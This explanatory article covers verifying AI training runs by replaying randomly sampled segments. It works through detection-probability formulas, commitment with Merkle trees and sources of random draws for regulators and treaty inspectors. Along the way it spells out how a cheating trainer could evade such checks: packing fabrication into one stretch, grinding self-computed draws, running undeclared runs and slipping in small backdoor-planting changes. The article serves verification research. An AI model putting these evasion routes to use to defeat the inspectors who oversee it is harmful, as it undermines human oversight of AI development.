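# Sampling training segments for replay: detection probability and compute cost

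## What an inspector checks when part of a training run is replayed

Replay is a way of checking how a machine-learning model was trained. The trainer hands over a record of the training run, and an inspector picks a segment of it, repeats the computation and checks whether the result matches the one the trainer reported. (Research papers usually call the trainer the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier".) The inspector might be a regulator, a rival government under a treaty or another scientist. Each wants to check, without repeating the whole run, whether the model came from the data and procedure that the trainer declared.

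### The training record

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. The training program takes a batch of examples, measures how badly the network does on them (the loss), works out which way each weight would have to move to bring the loss down (the gradient), and moves every weight a little in that direction. One such round is an update step. In its simplest form, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, take as their starting point, the step is

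$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla L(W_{t-1}; B_t)$$

where $W_t$ stands for the weights after step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $L$ for the average loss on that batch and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move.

Most large runs use a more elaborate update rule. The popular Adam optimizer, for instance, scales each update using running averages of past gradients. These averages are the optimizer state, and they change at every step along with the weights. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) therefore writes an update as a function that takes weights, optimizer state and a batch, and returns new weights and a new state. If you restart a run from the weights without the averages, the first steps will differ from the original ones, and an inspector who overlooked this would end up accusing honest trainers. So a checkpoint for replay has to include both the weights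 and the optimizer state, a requirement that *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) mentions only in a footnote.

A segment is the ℓ consecutive update steps between two neighbouring checkpoints, and a whole training run consists of N segments. For example, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained a copy of the small version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, for the experiments in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They ran 18,000 update steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000, so ℓ is 1,000 and N is 18. Each batch held 491,520 tokens (words or pieces of words), so each segment used about 490 million tokens.

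To replay a segment, an inspector needs the checkpoints, the code, the learning rate and other settings, the seeds of any random number generators, and information about which examples went into which batch and in what order. Together these make up the training record, or transcript. Jia and colleagues add a digital signature of the data in each batch, so that the trainer cannot hand over different data later. The trainer can likewise commit to the whole record by publishing a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents). Much of this takes little extra effort, since developers of large models already save checkpoints routinely.

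### One replay, step by step

Suppose the inspector picks the seventh segment of that 18-segment run. The inspector loads the weights and optimizer state from the step 6,000 checkpoint and confirms that the batches for steps 6,001 to 7,000 match the record. The inspector then runs those steps with the declared code and settings. This produces weights $\hat W$ to compare with the weights the trainer declared for step 7,000.

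The two will rarely agree to the last digit, because chips introduce small rounding differences even between honest repetitions, and so the inspector allows a tolerance. Jia and colleagues accept the segment if the distance between the two sets of weights is below a fixed bound. Choi and colleagues divide that distance by how far the weights travelled during the segment:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat W - W_{\text{end}}\rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat W - W_{\text{start}}\rVert + \lVert W_{\text{end}} - W_{\text{start}}\rVert\right)}$$

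A value of 0.01 then means that the replay missed the declared end by about one per cent of the distance covered in the segment. Dividing by that distance seems sensible because the learning rate usually shrinks towards the end of a run, so a gap that would be trivial in an early segment could be as large as the entire change in a late one. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest working systems for sampled replay, also uses a relative measure of this kind.

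Starting each replay from a declared checkpoint also limits the rounding differences. These accumulate over a full run, so two repetitions of the same training diverge. They have little time to grow over a short segment, and they don't carry over to the next replay, which starts from the next declared checkpoint.

A successful replay shows that the declared end checkpoint follows from the given starting checkpoint and batches, but not where the starting checkpoint came from. If a trainer invents the checkpoint at step 9,000 but trains honestly before and after it, segments 1 to 8 and 10 to 18 will replay perfectly. Only segment 9, which claims to lead from a real checkpoint to the invented one, will fail. The inspector can vouch for the whole run only if every segment is valid and the initial weights are checked separately, because no segment leads up to them. Jia and colleagues test statistically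 whether the initial weights look like random draws from the declared distribution or, if the trainer started from an existing model, require a record for that model too.

An inspector could replay all 18 segments, and might well do so for one small model under serious suspicion. Full replay is impractical as a routine check because it takes as much compute as the original training. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that routinely replayed whole runs would have to spend as much on audits as all AI developers together spend on training. Replaying one segment of their run takes an eighteenth of the original compute, or about 5.6 per cent.

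Besides cost, Shavit lists the obstacle that trainers are unlikely to hand their data, weights and settings to an inspector. He proposes using a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that is disconnected from the outside world. The trainer at first gives the inspector only hashes of the training record and later brings the record itself into the cluster. The inspector then learns whether the record matched the hashes and whether the checks succeeded. The cluster must be able to reproduce the trainer's computation, though not necessarily bit for bit. Choi and colleagues worry that this could be infeasible when the trainer uses proprietary or very expensive hardware.

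### How a segment can be false

A segment is fabricated if the declared computation does not produce its declared end state. This definition is deliberately broad and covers several kinds of cheating with different motives.

The crudest way to cheat is to declare a computation that never happened and make up its checkpoints. The trainer either writes down weights that no training produced or joins checkpoints from unrelated runs, perhaps to hide how the model was really made.

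In an undeclared data addition, the trainer runs everything in the record but also trains on other data. Someone who wants to use forbidden material would naturally do this. Choi and colleagues simulated it on their GPT-2 model by adding either 50 per cent more text from the same source or 5 per cent of computer code from GitHub to one segment. They first tried a test that takes little compute and checks for traces of the declared data in the checkpoints. It showed nothing unusual, which makes sense, since all the declared data was there and the inspector cannot test for data nobody has mentioned. Replay did show the difference, because the re-executed weights ended further from the declared ones than honest repetitions ended from each other. Choi and colleagues warn that their protocol as a whole does not deal with small additions, such as the handful of examples that might plant a backdoor.

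In the reverse case, the trainer skips computation and claims to have trained on more data than it used, either to save compute or to make the model sound better than it is. Choi and colleagues also simulated this, leaving out 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment's data. They relied on a statistical test that takes little compute to flag the segment, and reasonably inferred from the addition experiment that a replay would confirm the suspicion. A trainer can also combine skipping with addition, so that the segment contains the right amount of data but some of it is the wrong data.

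Nguyen and colleagues consider a trainer who tampers with the updates, for example by reversing the sign of gradients. An inspector who replays the segment does not need to know what the trainer did. If the declared batches, code and starting checkpoint do not produce the declared ending checkpoint, the trainer's account of the segment is false.

### From ownership disputes to rules on training

Jia and colleagues were concerned mainly with theft, not treaties. If a company's weights leak and somebody else claims to have trained the model, a court has to decide between them. The real trainer can show the intermediate checkpoints, while the thief has only the final weights. The other case was outsourced training, where a model's owner farms out work to machines that might return wrong results. In both cases, the cheat wants to do less work than honest training takes, so Jia and colleagues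 required that forging a training record take at least as much work as training the model.

Shavit applied the idea to the regulation of large training runs, where the trainer really did carry out the run and knows the true record in full. To cheat, the trainer needs a second, innocent-looking record that ends in the same weights. Cost is a much weaker defence here, because a company or government determined to hide a forbidden run might willingly pay double. Shavit named the problem Proof-of-Training-Transcript, judged it strictly harder than the original one, and left a provably secure and efficient solution to future work. Choi and colleagues then worked on a closely related problem, proving which data went into a model, and they too describe their tools as unproven heuristics.

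*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) observes that an inspector who could separately account for all the compute a trainer used would know that little was left over for forging records. This may bring back the easier problem, where the cheater has limited compute, as in the ownership case. But the inspector would then depend on the accounting, which is itself unfinished research.

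Interest in replay is ahead of the engineering so far. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found that three included re-running declared workloads. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists proof-of-learning and Shavit's variant among the mechanisms that still need research and development. Nguyen and colleagues tested their system on tiny models of 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Liu and Sharma tested models of up to about 2 billion weights, but their scheme relies mostly on other checks and uses replay occasionally.

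### Replay covers declared runs only

A trainer with enough chips can carry out two runs, truthfully declare the harmless one and leave the other undeclared. Every segment of the declared run will pass. Shavit similarly notes that if companies voluntarily published hashed records, this would not prove that they hadn't also trained models they never disclosed.

Baker and colleagues list four things the inspector must establish: that declarations of compute use are accurate, that the declared uses comply with the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Replay addresses only the first. It doesn't settle compliance, because a record that openly lists prohibited data will replay just as well as any other, but it does give the inspector a trustworthy record to examine.

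Inspectors need different evidence to detect undeclared work. In Shavit's design, chips save hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments, and the trainer must account for each hash the inspector finds with a training record. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that hash all traffic in and out of a data centre, and leave replay to a later stage in a separate facility. They aim only to stop the results of a secret run from leaving through the monitored cables, not to prevent the run itself. Neither approach helps with a site that inspectors don't know about, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous training requires fewer chips.

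The value of replay is limited. Baker and colleagues argue that a sensible cheater takes the least risky route, so a system of checks is roughly as good as its weakest part. Past some point, replaying more segments of a declared run only makes an undeclared run more attractive.

### Where opinions divide

Even for declared runs, people disagree about how an inspector should use replay. One view is that a modest number of randomly drawn segments is enough. Another is that the inspector should choose segments that look suspicious, much as Jia and colleagues had their verifier replay the largest weight changes in each epoch (one pass through the data). A third is that a partial chance of detection is enough to deter a covert cheater, one who breaks the rule only if it expects to keep looking compliant. Liu and Sharma would prefer a low-compute fingerprint of every update, with replay as an occasional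 challenge.

Much of the disagreement is about how much of a run a cheater must fabricate to gain anything. It also matters whether an inspector who samples and replays a fabricated segment can tell it from an honest one. The remaining question is how much compute and storage the replays and saved checkpoints need, compared with the training they are supposed to check.

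## How many segments must be replayed

When an inspector cannot replay a whole run, the simplest approach is to replay segments chosen at random. The inspector then doesn't need to know how the trainer cheated or where in the run. One failed replay shows that the record is false, so the sample only has to include at least one fabricated segment. A few dozen random draws will usually include one, however long the run is.

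The calculation behind that claim generously assumes that every segment is equally likely to be selected, that the trainer cannot know in advance which segments the inspector will choose, and that every fabricated segment in the sample fails replay while every honest one passes. Real replays make mistakes in both directions, which the calculation ignores for now.

### The basic calculation

Suppose the trainer fabricated a share $s$ of the segments. One random draw then misses the fabrication with probability $1-s$. If the draws are independent, all $k$ of them miss with probability $(1-s)^k$, and the detection probability is

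$$p = 1-(1-s)^k$$

With a tenth of the run fabricated, one draw misses 90 per cent of the time, two draws miss 81 per cent of the time and ten draws 35 per cent. After 29 draws the chance of a miss is below 5 per cent. To find the number of draws for a chosen detection probability, solve for $k$ and round up:

$$k = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-s)}$$

| Share of segments fabricated | Draws for 50% detection | Draws for 90% | Draws for 95% | Draws for 99% |
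|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When $s$ is small, the inspector needs about $3/s$ draws for 95 per cent detection, because $\ln(1-s)$ is close to $-s$ and $\ln(0.05)$ is close to $-3$. The sample must therefore be big enough to contain about three fabricated segments on average, or about 4.6 for 99 per cent detection.

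Raising the chance of detection takes relatively few extra replays. Doubling the number of draws squares the chance of a miss, so going from 29 draws to 58 reduces it from about 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Detecting smaller fabrications takes many more replays, because the number needed roughly doubles each time the inspector halves the fabricated share they want to catch. Whether a sample of 30 or 300 is adequate therefore depends almost entirely on the smallest share of segments a cheater would need to fabricate.

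An inspector with a fixed budget can solve the formula for the smallest share of fabricated segments that the budget can reliably detect. Ten draws give a 95 per cent chance of detection only if the trainer fabricated at least 26 per cent of the segments. With 100 draws the threshold falls to about 3 per cent, and with 1,000 to about 0.3 per cent.

If a trainer has fabricated a tenth of the run, replaying 29 random segments has a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. If all 29 pass, the inspector cannot conclude that there is a 95 per cent chance that less than a tenth of the run is false, because that probability also depends on how likely cheating seemed beforehand, which the formula does not include.

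### Why the length of the run hardly matters

The number of segments in the run, $N$, does not appear in the formula. If a tenth of the segments are false, 29 draws are enough whether the run has a thousand segments or a million, because each draw has the same one-in-ten chance of finding a false segment. For the same reason, an opinion poll of a large country needs hardly more respondents than a poll of a small one.

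Strictly speaking, the draws are not independent, because no inspector would replay the same segment twice. Each honest segment that leaves the pool makes the fabricated ones a slightly larger part of what remains, so the next draw is a little more likely to find one. If $d$ of the $N$ segments are fabricated, the exact probability that $k$ different draws all miss is

$$\frac{\binom{N-d}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}} = \frac{N-d}{N}\cdot\frac{N-d-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{N-d-k+1}{N-k+1}$$

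The numerator of the first fraction counts the samples that contain only honest segments, and the denominator counts all possible samples. Every factor after the first is smaller than $1-s$, so the simple formula gives slightly too many draws, never too few. Nuclear inspectors use an approximation of the same expression. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for checking outsourced fine-tuning, uses the expression to estimate how often a random sample would include an honest segment that fails by accident.

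The exact formula gives these numbers of draws for 95 per cent detection:

| Segments in the run | 1% of segments fabricated | 10 segments fabricated | 1 segment fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 25 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 258 | 258 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2,588 | 9,500 |
| 100,000 | 298 | 25,886 | 95,000 |

In a run of 1,000 segments with ten false ones, the inspector needs 258 draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the fabricated share stays at 1 per cent as the run grows, the number of draws levels off just below the 299 given by the simple formula. If the trainer instead fabricates a fixed number of segments, the number of draws grows in proportion to the run. With only one false segment among $N$, the chance of finding it in $k$ draws is $k/N$, so 95 per cent detection in a run of 1,000 takes 950 draws, almost the whole run.

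The number of segments that must be replayed is independent of a run's length only if longer runs contain proportionally more fabrication. They sometimes do, because a trainer who wants to skip a tenth of the computation has to skip ten times as much in a run ten times as long. But a single fabricated segment can also be enough to misrepresent much of a run. If a trainer joins the first half of one run to the second half of an unrelated one, only the segment containing the join fails replay. In a record of 1,000 segments, 29 random draws would find that segment with a probability of 2.9 per cent. The share of segments that would fail replay, $s$ in the formula, can therefore be tiny even when the model's declared history is mostly false.

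Very short runs cause a different problem, because an inspector may have to replay most of the segments. Choi and colleagues divided a GPT-2 run into 18 segments. If two of the 18 are false, the simple formula gives 26 draws, which is more segments than the run has. The exact answer is 14, which is still more than three quarters of the run. Sampling saves much compute only if the trainer saved enough checkpoints to divide the run into many segments.

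Choi and colleagues' protocol is weak against small changes. They consider this unavoidable in any check that uses much less compute than the original training, so they focus on records that misstate a substantial fraction of the data.

### The same arithmetic in cloud storage

Computer scientists worked on this problem years earlier for file storage. A customer who stores a large file with a company wants to check that the company still has all of it, without downloading the file. The company might have deleted parts that nobody reads to resell the space, or it might be hiding an accidental loss. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) proposed asking the company to prove that it still has a random sample of the file's blocks. Before uploading the file, the customer computes a small tag for each block. Later, the customer names some blocks at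 random, and the company's server must combine those blocks and their tags into one short answer that it could not produce without them.

The longer journal version, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, sets out the sampling calculation in detail. It is the same as the one for training segments, with blocks in place of segments. The paper finds that if the server has corrupted 1 per cent of a 10,000-block file, checking 460 blocks reveals the damage with a probability above 99 per cent. That agrees with the table above, where the simple formula gives 459 and the exact one gives 448. The paper also makes the point about length, noting that a constant number of blocks is enough for a given corrupted fraction, whatever the size of the file.

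Ateniese and colleagues put useful limits around the exact result too. In the notation for training runs, the detection probability lies between

$$1-\left(1-\frac{d}{N}\right)^k \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\left(1-\frac{d}{N-k+1}\right)^k$$

The simple formula gives the lower limit. For 258 draws from 1,000 segments, ten of them false, the limits are 92.5 and 97.0 per cent, and the exact detection probability is 95.0 per cent. When the inspector samples only a small fraction of the segments, the two limits nearly coincide, so the choice of formula makes little difference.

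Later papers still use this method. *Secure Cloud Storage Protocols with Data Dynamics Using Secure Network Coding Techniques* (2016) gives the detection probability as $1-(1-\beta)^l$, where $\beta$ is the corrupted fraction and $l$ the number of items checked. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) borrows random sampling from this earlier work because it lets the auditor calculate the chance of detection in advance.

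Storage auditors also had trouble detecting a single bad block. Ateniese and colleagues concede that basic spot checks give unsatisfactory guarantees when the server has corrupted only a few blocks, and that checking enough blocks to find one would defeat the purpose of sampling. Their remedy was to have the customer first encode the file with enough redundancy to reconstruct a few missing blocks from the rest. A server then has to corrupt many blocks to do lasting damage, which a random sample is good at detecting. With reasonable settings, the chance of a successful attack fell from about one in a hundred to about one in ten billion.

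The mathematics of storage auditing carries over to training runs, but using redundancy to fix its weakness has no obvious equivalent. Redundancy works for a file because the customer once had the correct version and can store extra information about it. An inspector never had the correct version of a training segment and can only get it by running the computation. A false segment also affects the rest of the run, because all later weights build on the weights at its end.

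Shavit applied similar sampling logic to the chips that store hashes of weights in his design. A trace on one chip is enough to expose a forbidden run, so he calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample for a 90 per cent chance of catching every large run within 30 days. A bigger run occupies more chips, so a smaller sample is enough to find it.

### Altered steps and affected segments

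The calculations so far count segments, but a cheater alters individual update steps. Assuming perfect recognition, a segment fails if even one of its steps is false, so the number of failed segments depends on how the altered steps are arranged.

Suppose that the trainer alters a share $a$ of the steps, scattered at random. A segment of $\ell$ steps escapes only if all its steps are honest, which has probability $(1-a)^\ell$. The share of affected segments is therefore

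$$s = 1-(1-a)^\ell$$

If the trainer alters 0.1 per cent of steps, scattered at random, and each segment has 100 steps, $s$ is about 9.5 per cent, and 30 draws give 95 per cent detection. If the trainer instead alters the same number of steps in one unbroken stretch, they fill a few segments completely, so only about 0.1 per cent of segments are false. In a run of a million steps, about 950 of the 10,000 segments are false in the first case and about ten in the second.

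The following numbers of draws give 95 per cent detection in that run of a million steps, 1,000 of them altered, for different segment lengths:

| Steps per segment | Segments in the run | Draws if the altered steps are scattered | Draws if they are in one stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2,990 | 2,990 |
| 10 | 100,000 | about 300 | 2,950 |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 30 | 2,588 |

If the altered steps are scattered, longer segments require fewer draws but more work per draw, so the total stays at about 3,000 replayed steps whichever length the inspector uses. If the altered steps form one unbroken stretch, longer segments require much more replay. Segments of 100 steps, for example, require 2,588 draws, or 258,800 replayed steps. Short segments therefore never require many more replayed steps than long ones and can require far fewer, but the trainer has to save many more checkpoints.

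Shorter segments would greatly reduce the replay needed to check the GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues. If the trainer had fabricated the last 2,000 of the 18,000 steps, an inspector with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would have to replay 14 randomly chosen segments, or 14,000 steps, for a 95 per cent chance of detection. With a checkpoint every 20 steps, 100 of the 900 segments would be false, and the inspector would have to replay only 26 segments, or 520 steps.

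The trainer chooses how the false segments are arranged, and it knows where the segment boundaries are because it saves the checkpoints. A careful inspector should therefore plan for the false segments to form one unbroken stretch, unless there is good reason to think the cheating has to be spread out. Tampered training data often is spread out because of how training works. In one attack tested by Nguyen and colleagues, the trainer corrupts 10 per cent of the training examples. Each update uses a batch of 128 examples, so practically every batch contains some corrupted ones. Every segment is therefore false, and replaying any one of them is enough to catch the cheating.

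Liu and Sharma replay single updates, so they do not need to convert steps to segments. Their system selects each update for replay with a fixed probability, which they set at 1 per cent in their tests. If the trainer made $d$ invalid updates, the chance that the system selects none of them is $0.99^d$. The chance of detection is therefore about 10 per cent for ten invalid updates and 95 per cent for 299. It depends on the number of invalid updates, while the length of the run affects only the amount of work.

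To test this, Liu and Sharma added, removed or swapped varying amounts of training text and measured how often the system detected the changes. The detection rates matched the calculated ones almost exactly. But Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run, which favours the inspector. A trainer who packed the same amount of forbidden text into fewer batches would make fewer invalid updates and have a better chance of escaping detection.

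Fixing the percentage of segments to replay, rather than the number, can also leave too few draws to detect cheating reliably when segments are long. Su and colleagues define the sample as a fraction of the segments and tested segments of up to 2,000 steps to save storage. A run of 100,000 steps would contain 50 segments of that length. Replaying 10 per cent of them means five draws, which have only a 42 per cent chance of finding a false segment if five of the 50 are false. With one-step segments, the same 10 per cent would be 10,000 draws, and detection would be practically certain. Su and colleagues do recommend choosing the segment length and the sampled fraction together, along with the deposit that a cheating trainer would lose.

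### A test with known fabrications

Nguyen and colleagues tested the basic formula directly by fabricating parts of training runs and counting how many went undetected. Their SciCheck system divides each run into segments of 50 steps and replays ten distinct segments chosen at random. They used three kinds of small network: one that classifies particle-physics data, a convolutional network (CNN) that tells cats from dogs, and an autoencoder that reproduces handwritten digits.

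The simulated cheater trained honestly for the first part of the run and then stopped. For every remaining segment, it submitted its last real checkpoint as both the start and the end. Replaying such a segment moves the weights, so the result misses the declared end by the full distance they travel. The tolerance was never higher than 84 per cent of that distance, so every completely fabricated segment in a sample failed. Such a segment could pass only if it was not sampled, which made the simulation a good test of the sampling formula.

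For each type of network and each fabricated share they tested 45 runs:

| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted to pass, at most | Measured pass rates across the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

Most of these pass rates agree well with the prediction, given that a single run changes a rate by about two percentage points. The exception is the CNN with 10 per cent of segments fabricated, where 22 of the 45 runs (49 per cent) passed. The simple formula predicts 35 per cent, and the exact formula predicts only 30 per cent because the CNN's runs were short, at 83 segments.

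Nguyen and colleagues could trace each of these 22 runs because they knew the random seeds behind the draws. In 21 of them, the sample happened to contain no fabricated segment. If the 45 samples were independent, the probability of drawing that many samples without a fabricated segment is about 1 per cent. But the experiment had nine such groups of 45 runs, so one result this unlikely is not a strong reason to doubt the formula.

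The remaining run passed even though its sample included a false segment, the one during which training had stopped. The cheater had actually computed the first 35 of that segment's 50 steps, so the replay missed the declared end by 58 per cent of the distance, within that network's tolerance of 65 per cent. The formula does not cover this case because it assumes that every false segment in the sample fails.

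Ten draws were too few for the smallest fabrication. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 draws would catch at least 95 per cent of runs with a tenth of their segments fabricated, using one to four seconds of replay on these tiny models. For the CNN, the exact formula reduces the number to 23.

The results give little information about a cheater who needs to alter only one segment, perhaps to plant a backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that ten draws would have a 12 per cent chance of finding that segment in their shortest runs and a 1.5 per cent chance in their longest.

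## Fixing the record before the segments are chosen

If a trainer fabricated a tenth of a run, replaying 29 randomly chosen segments will expose it about 95 per cent of the time, but only if the trainer had to fix the whole record before learning which segments the inspector would replay. In a run of 1,000 segments, a trainer who knows the 29 in advance can compute those honestly and make up the other 971. Every replay then succeeds, although the trainer did less than 3 per cent of the declared work.

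A trainer who can edit the record after the draw can cheat in the same way, by waiting for the inspector's list, computing the listed segments and inserting the results into the record. The formula $(1-s)^k$ gives the chance that $k$ random picks miss a fixed set of fabricated segments, so it does not apply if the trainer can change that set after seeing the picks. The trainer must therefore be unable to predict the draws or to change the record after learning them.

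### Hashes and Merkle trees

The trainer can fix the record before the draw by handing over a cryptographic hash of it, which takes up only a few bytes. Handing over the whole record would also work, but few trainers would agree to that, and Shavit points out that a single checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes.

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, it is impractical to find two files with the same hash or to recover a file from its hash. Once the inspector holds the hash, the trainer cannot swap the file for another, and the inspector learns nothing about its contents until the trainer reveals them. Short, predictable items such as learning rates need extra care, because the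 inspector could hash every plausible value and see which one matches. The trainer can prevent this by attaching a long random number to each such item before hashing it.

Even a small rounding difference changes a hash. A trainer that deletes a checkpoint and recomputes it later will probably get slightly different weights, so it has to keep the original files unless its computation repeats exactly. The inspector shouldn't compare hashes after a replay either, because rounding differences would often make an honest segment fail. A matching hash shows that the trainer revealed the checkpoint it committed to, but not that one checkpoint leads to the next.

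A single hash of the whole record would be awkward for sampling, because the inspector would need the whole record to check it. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. The trainer first hashes the data for each segment. In SciCheck, the system of Nguyen and colleagues, these data are the starting weights and optimizer state, the state of any random changes to the training images, the list of batches and the final weights. The trainer then joins neighbouring hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. For a run of eight segments with hashes $h_1$ to $h_8$, the calculation is

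$$a = H(h_1\|h_2),\quad b = H(h_3\|h_4),\quad c = H(h_5\|h_6),\quad e = H(h_7\|h_8)$$

$$R = H\big(H(a\|b)\,\|\,H(c\|e)\big)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means writing one string after another. The trainer publishes only the root $R$.

To reveal segment 3, the trainer hands over the segment's data and its hash path, which consists of the three hashes $h_4$, $a$ and $H(c\|e)$. The inspector hashes the data to get $h_3$, combines it with $h_4$ to get $b$, combines $a$ with $b$, and combines the result with $H(c\|e)$. If this gives $R$, the data are the ones the trainer committed to. Paths grow slowly with the length of the run. A run of 1,000 segments needs ten hashes per path, and a run of a million needs 20, or 640 bytes.

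### From commitment to replay

A check that satisfies both conditions runs in this order:

1. The trainer carries out the run and saves the training record.
2. The trainer builds the Merkle tree and gives the root to the inspector or publishes it.
3. The inspector draws the segments, using random numbers that the trainer could not have known at step 2.
4. The trainer reveals the drawn segments with their hash paths, and the inspector checks them against the root.
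5. The inspector replays each segment and compares the result with the declared end.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft about agreements between rival states, applies the same order to everything a data centre does. Devices like those of Cankaya and colleagues hash the data centre's traffic, and the owner keeps the traffic itself. The inspector later challenges a random subset of the hashes, and the owner brings the matching data into an isolated room for checking. Because the hashes stay valid, inspectors can re-check old records with better software, so a cheater would have to anticipate methods that don't exist yet. Shavit sees a similar advantage in having trainers commit before they know which tests the inspector will run. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret.

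At step 4, a trainer might refuse to reveal a segment or claim that the file is lost. The inspector has to count either as a failed check. If the inspector drew another segment instead, a cheater would claim to have lost every fabricated segment that came up, and would always pass. Cankaya treats missing data, and data that do not match their hash, as outright failures. A mismatch during replay only starts an investigation, since the cause could be a technical fault. Shavit compares a refusal to cooperate with one in a financial audit, where refusing is itself a sign of guilt.

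Excusing even one missing file makes fabrication harder to detect. Suppose the inspector draws 29 segments and excuses one missing file. A trainer who fabricated a tenth of the run then escapes if the sample contains at most one fabricated segment, which raises the chance of escape from about 5 per cent to 20 per cent. The inspector would need 46 draws to bring that chance back below 5 per cent. A fairer way to treat honest accidents is to let the trainer declare lost checkpoints before the draw. If the checkpoint between two segments is gone, the inspector can replay the two as one long segment.

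This procedure comes from grid computing, in which a project splits a huge calculation among many computers it does not control. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Mironov, 2001) points out that participants paid for their work have a reason to claim credit for calculations they never did. *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery* (Murugesan and Du) explains commitment-based sampling, a solution to this problem that Du and colleagues published in 2004. The participant puts all its results into a Merkle tree and sends the root to the project's supervisor, who then picks random results and recomputes them.

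In one example, a supervisor searching for drug molecules pays a participant $200 to score 100 million ways of fitting two molecules together. The participant returns the 100 best, and the supervisor wants to know whether it tried all 100 million. For a job with ten billion scores, Murugesan and Du estimate that sending all the results would take 20 gigabytes. With a Merkle tree and 1,000 samples, the participant sends only 0.53 megabytes, and the supervisor repeats one ten-millionth of the work. That many samples can reliably expose a participant only if it skipped about 0.3 per cent of the scores or more, so a participant that wants to escape reliable detection must skip fewer than about 30 million of the ten billion.

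Most of those scores are independent, so the supervisor can check any of them in isolation. Training segments depend on each other because each one starts where the last one ended. Murugesan and Du came closer to this case when they applied a modified version of the scheme to a second docking program, which moves a molecule step by step and keeps or rejects each move.

### Where the random draw comes from

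The simplest option is for the inspector to choose the segments privately after receiving the root. This works well if only the inspector needs convincing, but nobody else can tell whether the choice was random. Other parties to a treaty might suspect that the inspector had warned the trainer, and the trainer might suspect the inspector of choosing segments with commercially valuable data. An inspector who draws up the list early also has to protect it from theft, so it is safer to draw it up after the commitment.

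The two sides can instead produce the random number together. The inspector picks a secret number and publishes its hash, the trainer then announces its own number, and the inspector reveals the secret. They combine the two numbers and use the result to select the segments. As long as one side picks its number at random, the other cannot bias the result. The side that reveals last sees the result first and could break off if it dislikes the draw. The rules therefore need to cover this case, and if the trainer breaks off, it should fail the check.

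A third option is a public beacon, a source that regularly publishes fresh random numbers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the hash of the next block on the ledger (a shared, tamper-evident log) where the trainer posted its root. That hash does not exist when the trainer commits, and anyone can later confirm that the inspector used it correctly. But whoever produces the next block may be able to discard it and try again. This is usually expensive on a large public ledger, but on a small one run by a few research groups, the trainer or an ally might produce many of the blocks.

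The trainer can also calculate the draw from the commitment, for example by hashing the root again and reading the result as a list of segment numbers. Nobody has to wait for an inspector or a beacon, and the trainer can publish the root, the drawn segments and their paths together. Murugesan and Du mention a non-interactive version of their scheme, with no exchange between supervisor and participant.

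The drawback is that the trainer sees the draw before anyone else and can retry in private. If the draw includes a fabricated segment, the trainer changes something trivial, such as the last digit of an invented weight, and gets a new root and a new draw. With 29 draws and a tenth of the run fabricated, each attempt has a 4.7 per cent chance of missing all the fabricated segments, so the trainer needs about 21 attempts on average. Each attempt takes only a few hashes, so a computer would finish them all in a fraction of a second.

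The inspector therefore has to make a lucky draw so unlikely that even an enormous number of attempts won't produce one. A common way to set the limit is as a power of two. To push the chance of passing below $2^{-64}$ when a tenth of the run is false, the inspector needs

$$k = \frac{64\,\ln 2}{-\ln 0.9} \approx 421.04$$

which rounds up to 422 draws. The table compares this with a draw that the trainer gets only once.

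| Share of segments fabricated | One attempt, 95% detection | Pass chance below $2^{-64}$ | Pass chance below $2^{-128}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 64 | 128 |
| 10% | 29 | 422 | 843 |
| 1% | 299 | 4,414 | 8,828 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 44,340 | 88,679 |

At a billion attempts a second, $2^{64}$ attempts take about 585 years. But large AI developers own hundreds of thousands of chips, and if 100,000 chips each reached that speed, they would finish in about two days. Against such a trainer the stricter limit looks more sensible, and it requires about 29 times as many replays as a draw from a beacon. In a run of only 1,000 segments, even the looser limit requires replaying about 340 of them (slightly fewer than in the table, because the inspector never draws the same segment twice). A self-computed draw seems hard to justify for training runs, since it is easy to wait for a random number from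 outside.

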